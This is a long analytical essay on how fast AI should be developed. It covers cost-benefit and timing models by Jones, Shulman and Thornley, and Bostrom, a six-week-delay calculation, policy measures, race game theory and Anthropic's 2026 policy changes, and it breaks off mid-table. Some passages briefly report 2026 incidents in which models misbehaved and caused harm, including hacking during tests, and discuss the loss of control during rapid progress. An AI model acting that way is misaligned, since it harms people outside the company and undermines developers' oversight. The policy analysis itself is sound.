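Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if society also counts one future generation the size of the present population. In ten million simulations that Jones ran with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

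These percentages look much too high, even on Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks. With matching units, even the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the baseline assumptions.

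The simpler calculation still holds. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety for a year costs a country about $850 per person, so the programme is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on how effective safety research is, which we can't infer from the value of life. The first few billion dollars might well achieve far more than Jones's baseline implies, since researchers would presumably start with the most promising projects.

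Lashkari objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, although most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Any benefits these proposals postpone must therefore be counted along with the spending. Lashkari also points out that people learn about the danger as they adopt AI, so the choice is poorly described as a single decision made at the start.

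### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with the methods US agencies already use. They argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all. They object to the common argument for reducing extinction risk that appeals to the vast number of people who might live in the future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices.

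They consider a ten-year, $400 billion US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
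2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

Even on these deliberately cautious figures, the benefits to Americans alive today are worth about $517 billion, which exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

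The main weakness is the 0.1 percentage point figure, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. The programme has some margin, since it would break even at about 0.06. But per dollar, it would have to provide roughly eleven times as much protection as spending does in Jones's baseline. At most $10 billion of the budget goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to pandemic measures. These are easier to justify because they would also help against ordinary outbreaks. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

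Shulman and Thornley make a good case for spending more on protection, but not for slowing AI down. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deny people technologies that would improve and extend their lives.

### The launch rule

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on those lost years. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of later generations does not make it worse. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is not safe for existing people either. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

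The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would provide medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

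(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 2.9%, so *x* has to be below about 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the rule would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. The rule also treats each year as equally valuable, however many years someone already has. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. The rule also compares developing superintelligence now with never developing it, although it could be developed later.

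### The best date

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die who would otherwise have benefited. In Bostrom's timing model, *p* is the probability that a launch kills everyone, and safety work lowers it at a rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year, and at a rate *m*₁ after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. The best moment to launch is when

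*r* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the benefit of waiting a little longer. The risk falls, and people get a little more of their ordinary lives. The right side is the loss, because some people die who had a probability of 1 − *p* of living for centuries. Rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch threshold *p*\* is about 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 50% should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to that level, while someone who starts at 5% should launch immediately.

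Long delays make sense only when the risk of catastrophe is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting barely reduces it. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because the risk soon becomes small.

Bostrom then makes several changes to the model to make it more realistic. The table shows what the formulas give when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

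| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic model** | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **Future years count 3% less for each year of waiting** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| **Life after the launch is twice as good** | None | 6.7 years |
| **Extra years of life matter less to people who already have many** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay in the second row because it reduces the value of distant centuries, while the danger of dying at the launch is near. If life after the launch is better, people lose more by waiting. Diminishing returns are again a reason for caution, since a person who values the next 40 years far more than the last 40 of 1,400 has less reason to gamble. None of these changes makes the launch safe. In the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk would still launch with about a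 21% chance of killing everyone.

The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.76%. People have an average of 40 years left, but far fewer than one in forty die each year because most deaths come late in life. With the actual rate in the formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The correction shrinks for delays of several decades, as the people alive today grow old, but it is large for the delays of a few months or years that developers might realistically consider.

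### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, safety work has lowered the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress would speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it. They could run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress before the easier problems run out.

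If so, a month of delay after the system exists removes more risk than a month of delay beforehand. Bostrom therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing before using it at full scale, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of the scenarios he calculates, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. Sometimes it is best to speed up the earlier stage to reach the productive period sooner.

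A fixed pause is still crude, because nobody will know the exact risk when the system is ready. Bostrom models a developer who initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and who runs a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system usually fails these tests and a fairly safe one usually passes. The best policy in this model is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. But such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if the people in charge will act on a failure.

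The advice assumes that most of the useful safety work doesn't have to happen before the system exists, which nobody can test yet. If it does, rushing through the earlier stage sacrifices that work. The system must also be safe enough to study, and the test incidents of 2026 showed that models can cause harm outside a company before it releases them. Finally, the developer must be able to stop at the right moment, although Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. A developer that rushes to build the system and then can't pause has made matters worse.

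### Who and what the launch rule leaves out

Many critics reject the person-affecting view because most people care whether humanity continues after them. Even a modest concern of this kind can justify a longer wait. In the basic model, where the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years maximises the life expectancy of people alive today, at about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

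Bostrom calls the person-affecting view one perspective among several and leaves the interests of possible future people to later work. In an earlier paper, he found that if those people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. He has told critics that the person-affecting view should not be adopted on its own but could form part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is a fair reason to study the view, but not to ignore future people when choosing a launch date, and Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

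Concern for relatives is different because they already exist. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as certain death for 97% of people. Few people would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and anyone who cares about humanity's survival should find the gamble even worse, since it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replies that 97% is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not a risk that people ought to accept, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that we can't decide whether to launch on life expectancy alone.

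Another objection is that the launch rule uses average life expectancy, which doesn't show how unequal the gains may be. Suppose only a tenth of people get the new medicine. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years instead of 1,400, and the rule still permits a risk of up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years of life.

Bostrom discusses inequality mainly in terms of timing. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that prioritises the worst off would therefore favour less delay. This is a good argument if the benefits reach those people. He recognises that citizens of the leading country, or the people who run a successful launch, might gain far more than others, but treats that question as outside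 the paper's scope.

Ordinary medical research might also slow ageing and make lives much longer without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker and safer AI. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment, or even a firm expectation of one, could make a much longer delay worthwhile. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch might make sense. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

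Life expectancy without superintelligence makes a large difference to the basic formula. If people could expect to live another 200 years without it, the annual death rate, *m*₀, would fall to 0.5%. If safety work cut the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, it would then be best to launch once the risk reached about 4%, which would mean waiting 24 years if it started at 50%. Funding ageing research would therefore also mean that people lose less by waiting for safer AI.

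### A six-week delay

Most real decisions are about much shorter delays. Six weeks, for example, is the minimum length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. A rough calculation for a delay of that length needs only a few assumptions:

- About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of 8.2 billion.
- The delayed AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths.
- All of its medical benefits arrive six weeks later than they otherwise would.

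About 6.9 million people die in six weeks, so the delay costs about 0.7 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion, and the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

0.7 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0085 percentage points

That is about one chance in 12,000. Bostrom's slightly higher figure for daily deaths would make it 0.0087 percent. The deaths could come after the six-week delay. If the AI's medical benefits build up over decades, the delay shifts the whole build-up by six weeks, and the total loss is the number of lives AI medicine would save in six weeks once fully in use.

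The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of the delay in lives | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | 0.7 million | 0.0085 |
| **AI would prevent 1% of deaths** | 0.07 million | 0.00085 |
| **AI would prevent half of deaths** | 3.5 million | 0.042 |
| **AI would prevent all deaths** | 6.9 million | 0.084 |
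| **Benefits slip by only one week** | 0.12 million | 0.0014 |
| **Benefits slip by three months** | 1.5 million | 0.018 |

It is easy to overlook that delaying a model may not delay its benefits by the same amount. A new drug can spend years in clinical trials, so a six-week delay to the model that helps design it may hardly affect when patients receive it. Another company's model might also do the same work in the meantime. But patients could wait more than six extra weeks if a research team breaks up or misses its turn to use a computing cluster.

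Delay looks less harmful if we count years of life instead of lives, because AI medicine would mostly save old people, while extinction would also kill the young. If each person saved gains 15 years and the average victim of extinction loses 40, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.0032 points. But if AI medicine would give everyone centuries of life, as Bostrom supposes, the old and the young would lose about the same number of years, and this adjustment would disappear.

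Lost income, by contrast, raises the break-even reduction. Suppose the delay also costs the world $500 billion. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to 50,000 lives and barely changes the break-even reduction. At $1 million a life, which may be closer to what people in poorer countries could pay, it is equivalent to 500,000 lives and raises the break-even reduction by about 70%.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.0085 percentage points in the probability of extinction, but we can work out how high someone must think the risk is for the delay to be worthwhile. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, six weeks of it removes about 1.2% of the existing risk. At a risk of 5%, the delay lowers the probability of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, seven times the reduction needed to justify it. Under the original assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.7%.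 That threshold rises to about 7% if AI would prevent all deaths, as Bostrom's model comes close to assuming.

This requires that the developer use the six weeks for safety work and that the delay create no new dangers. Suppose the delay lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points but also has a one-in-ten chance of letting a less careful competitor take the lead, which would raise the risk by a full point. The delay would then raise the risk by 0.04 points overall. For anyone who takes a risk of a few per cent seriously, the strongest objection to a short delay is therefore that it would fail to reduce the risk or would increase it. The objection that too many people would die because of the delay is much weaker, unless AI is about to end most deaths.

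The deaths caused by delay matter more when the delay is long. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a five-year halt would lead to 30 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to prevent as many in expectation. If AI would prevent all deaths, the halt would lead to 300 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 3.7 points, which is more than many forecasters' estimates of the total risk.

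## Choosing a measure that fits the risk

A five-year halt requires far more evidence than a six-week delay, and some precautions hardly slow AI development at all. The table compares seven measures. Most of the entries are rough judgments.

| Measure | Main danger it addresses | What people give up | How easily it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure of tests and incidents** | Faults that outsiders would not learn about | Very little | Easily, though nobody can recall published details |
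| **Testing before release** | Misuse and known kinds of misbehaviour | Weeks of access | Easily |
| **Staged release** | Misuse and disruption | Early access for some users | Easily, until the developer publishes the model itself |
| **If-then commitments** | Whatever danger the trigger describes | Nothing at first, perhaps a lot later | Often too easily |
| **Speed limits** | Loss of control during rapid progress | Some progress, depending on the limit | Fairly easily |
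| **A pause** | Any danger from more capable models | All the benefits of those models while it lasts | Easily on paper, less so in politics |
| **Faster work on defences** | Misuse and accidents | Money | Easily |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to justify, because it delays almost nothing and improves the evidence for every later decision. But it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. Companies can redact the parts that matter, and a duty to report faults gives them a reason not to look for any.

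Testing before release catches the faults testers think to look for. It does nothing about models a company is still using internally, and the incidents of 2026 began with such models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would therefore require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, but expects disputes over any decision to block a model because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

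Staged release lets a developer watch what a few users do before admitting more. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) cites the worry about GPT-2 as a reason to doubt today's warnings, since the model now "seems quaint". The worry probably was a false alarm, but acting on it only delayed the full release by nine months. Staging fails when the harm takes longer to appear than the gap between stages.

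An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step once a stated capability or warning sign appears. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model until its safeguards have withstood attacks by outside experts. People who disagree about the risk can all accept this, because sceptics expect the condition never to be met. The promise depends on how well the test detects the condition, and developers may not have the safeguard ready in time. If the trigger is vague, people can also disagree about whether it has been met, as when METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. And a company that made the promise voluntarily can change it when keeping it becomes expensive.

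Speed limits restrict how fast capabilities grow. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland reports modelling in which this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But postponing one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. A speed limit therefore has to restrict whatever is driving progress.

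A pause is the only one of these measures that protects against dangers nobody has thought to test for, but whether it ends depends on politics. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. Moratoriums on human cloning, however, have become lasting bans in many countries. A pause could also end too abruptly, since chips would accumulate during it. In a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reader agrees that pausing and then removing all limits would make a sudden leap more likely, but replies that nobody is proposing that.

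Work on defences, such as fixing software, preparing vaccines and hardening power grids, is useful even if fears about AI are exaggerated, because criminals and natural outbreaks exist anyway. But it can't make a model obey its developers, and a software fix protects only the people who install it.

### The value of waiting

When a step can't be undone and better information is coming, delay has value even for a decision-maker who has no special dislike of risk. Suppose a government is considering whether to let an AI system run the electricity grid. The engineers who know how to run it by hand would leave, so the change would be permanent. There is an 80% chance that the system is sound, in which case it is worth 10 units in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance of a hidden fault, which would cost 30 units in each period. The expected gain per period is

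0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Adopting the system now therefore looks worthwhile. But suppose researchers will know by the end of the first period whether the fault exists. If the government waits until then, it can adopt the system if it is sound and reject it if it is not, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt now, permanently** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
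| **Wait for the research** | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Wait, but learn nothing** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Adopt now, if the change were reversible** | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Waiting is worth 4 units more than adopting now, but only because the change is permanent and the research gives an answer. If the research is equally reliable for sound and faulty systems, waiting is better as long as the research is right more than about 71% of the time.

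Sometimes the only way to find a fault is to use the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by doing, as opposed to learning by waiting. If the government can learn only by doing, it could start with a tenth of the grid. The expected gain is 0.2 in the first period and 7.4 in the second: 8 from expanding a sound system, minus 0.6 for being stuck with a tenth of a faulty one. The total of 7.6 is nearly as good as waiting for research and much better than adopting the system everywhere.

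Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not know exactly what a firm is learning or how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes with the evidence, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The firm in their model favors expansion more than society does, so if the firm wants to go slower than the cap, the regulator has no reason to object. The proof assumes a single firm that cannot break the cap, so it does not cover rivals or evasion.

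### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or crippling cyberattacks, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

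extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

*μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. In the example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the expected loss per year is 0.5% of the full loss. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which by the model's formula falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption should begin in the least dangerous sectors, and it usually speeds up later.

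The old technology in the example improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Under the formula, the first sectors switch sooner in the faster case, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors wait longer because a more capable technology does more damage once they can't switch back. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison.

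The result that faster improvement calls for slower adoption depends on several assumptions:

- The damage after a disaster is greater than everything the technology produces. In sectors where it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.
- Damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.
- Some sectors cannot switch back.
- Society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology.
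- Nobody can prevent the harmful uses. If regulation could, faster adoption might be best.

The periods of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The two technologies start equally good, so early adopters gain nothing at first, and growth must stay below the 4% discount rate, far below the 10% that Jones considered. The assumption about learning is also doubtful for AI, since many faults appear only in use. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say that early adoption might teach people how to use the technology safely.

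The model is about using AI in schools, hospitals and factories. It offers little guidance on whether to train more capable models, so it supports staged adoption better than a pause in research. It also supports regulation, because firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. The ideal remedy is a tax for each sector that reflects the damage its firms would not pay for. If that is impractical, regulators can still help by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks smaller.

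### The extra-time test

Waiting is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, judges proposals to slow down by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense" by this test. Models that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 do misbehave in revealing ways, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

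The history of the field gives some support to the idea that alignment research benefits from having capable models to study. Before large language models, alignment researchers had little to work on except theory and toy experiments. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause relies on the same idea.

But the 2023 letter did say how the time should be used. Laboratories and outside experts would spend six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, and developers would help governments build up regulation. Neither task requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei now wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Companies could have started working out that arrangement in 2023. Preparation that takes years has to start before the danger arrives. If a system for monitoring chips under a treaty takes five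 years to build, waiting until the models are worth studying may be too late.

People who defend the 2023 call still have to show that this work required a pause. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that November while development continued. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists other uses for extra time, including better collective decision-making and preparing society for advanced AI. Governments can also begin these without stopping anyone's research. The useful question is therefore what people could finish in time only with a delay. In 2023, the need for this work was a good argument for starting it but a weak one for halting training. The case for slowing down is stronger in 2026, provided that companies use the time for safety.

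### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Even a well-used delay can do harm if it hands the lead to a less careful rival. The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this fear could make two competitors race even though both expect to lose by it. They are trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, but a failure ruins both. In the winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are

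leader = *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − *π*) × *D*

Here *π* is the probability that the system is safe, *V* is the value of the prize, *D* is each side's loss from a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of deployment. The advantage of leading is the difference between the two payoffs, *π* × *V* − *I*. *D* cancels out because both sides lose the same amount in a catastrophe.

Suppose *π* is 80%, *V* is 4, *D* is 20 and *I* is 1. The leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower 4. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the expected losses rise to 5.8 and 8, but leading is still better by 2.2. Tan calls the range of prizes that create this conflict the "suicide region". It runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when *D* is 20, and a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

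Concern about safety can make the race worse. If each side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of leading rises from 2.2 to 4.2. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It might speed the race up.

This reasoning assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. In the numerical example, a competitor who could count on the other to wait would be choosing between a loss of 1.8 and no loss, and would wait too, so the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision.

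Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, makes the same point with two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too, but if it isn't, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does. Expecting a rival to rush can therefore make it rush. But this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side may rush whatever the other does.

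Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result than Tan by modeling two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, permanent racing is unstable, and a leader has a selfish reason to stop until safety knowledge catches up. The leader's restraint lowers the risk in this model, whereas in Tan's it only lets someone else take the same gamble.

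Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Tan's result is therefore most relevant when firms can't see what their competitors are doing or don't trust them to stop.

### Coordination, verification and spending a lead

A shared rule removes much of the reason to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. This period lasts 18 months when the companies race, but would last 69 months under a rule that suits their joint interests. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, but much of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of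 its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk only to about 54%.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, and set how strongly the companies respond to competition to make them race at that speed. The comparison between one company and all of them is more useful than the percentages. Amodei also notes that some agreements between companies to slow down are legally difficult and would need government support.

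Tan would change the payoffs instead. One option is to make developers post a large sum in advance, which they forfeit if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the sum would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that, but a smaller sum would still help. The other option is to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower about 44% would be enough. Companies might be able to agree to that, but it is hard to imagine rival governments trusting such a promise.

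Any agreement also needs verification. Carlsmith thinks chips are the best thing to monitor, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but automated research could speed it up again.

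Verification can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan points out that a competitor that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. International inspectors may also need access to trade secrets to judge whether a model is safe, and no government wants its rivals to see those secrets.

A developer with a lead can avoid these difficulties by using that time for safety work. If it is six months ahead, it can devote up to six months to safety without falling behind or needing anyone's permission. But a lead of a few months gives it little time, and racing to build a larger one increases the pressure on everyone else. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though the remaining companies would still pose the original danger.

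### An international pause or a slower pace

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than using up the American lead. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI does much of the safety research, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

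Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. Until then Amodei favours pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei runs a company that would gain from being allowed to continue, but *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* notes that a leading company might also find a pause convenient, since its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

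They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, and nobody has good evidence for either estimate. If a year or two is enough, the United States might manage it before other countries catch up. If it takes ten, a domestic slowdown will be too short, and only an international agreement could provide more time.

Carlsmith takes a position between them and thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if a pause worked as intended. A large coalition that controlled chips could probably hold a pause for that long, but not for decades. Carlsmith also warns that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could itself become dangerously powerful. That risk and the chance of losing ground to authoritarian states count against a pause, as do the delayed medicines. Carlsmith would rather have safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability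 than a single pause after which the race resumes.

Political support for a pause may change quickly as AI becomes more capable, so the fact that a pause is unpopular now is weak evidence that it will always be infeasible. Systems for verifying a pause would take longer to build than political support. Lifland and Amodei both support mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. These measures cost little compared with a pause, and governments would need many of the same systems to enforce one.

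## How AI companies have chosen

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or training runs, although no law required it. Such decisions can be judged by asking what triggered them, what the company gave up, what it did with the time, who could check, and who could reverse them. The company itself can nearly always reverse them, because its restraint is voluntary.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

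In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its models became dangerous enough to need safeguards it did not yet have, and to resume only once it had them. In May 2025, the company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that the policy required. Because those safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to stop training.

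In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Under the revised policy, it would still delay if it had a significant lead, until it either lost that lead or could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained. It also promised regular public risk reports.

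The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the competition they now cite. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop US states from regulating AI. Still, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made pausing difficult, which is when such a promise matters most.

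### The threshold for faster research

The July 2026 version of the policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of that research plausibly explains the change.

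The August risk report put the speed-up below two, which mattered because two was Anthropic's threshold. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but METR's criticism is still sound because readers of the public report could not see how close the company was to the threshold.

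On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it requires only that the company expect the acceleration. The filing left open whether progress had already doubled by the policy's measure. METR's figures don't settle this either, because they compare recent progress with the average pace since March 2024, while the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier pace.

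Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. After the February revision, it had to pause in that case only if it judged that it had a significant lead.

### Pauses after the hacking incidents

The table compares four decisions from the second half of 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | Use of the time | What outsiders can go on |
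|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic pauses some training (summer)** | Two incidents during tests | Several weeks of training and work on new features | Security and safeguards | Anthropic's own account |
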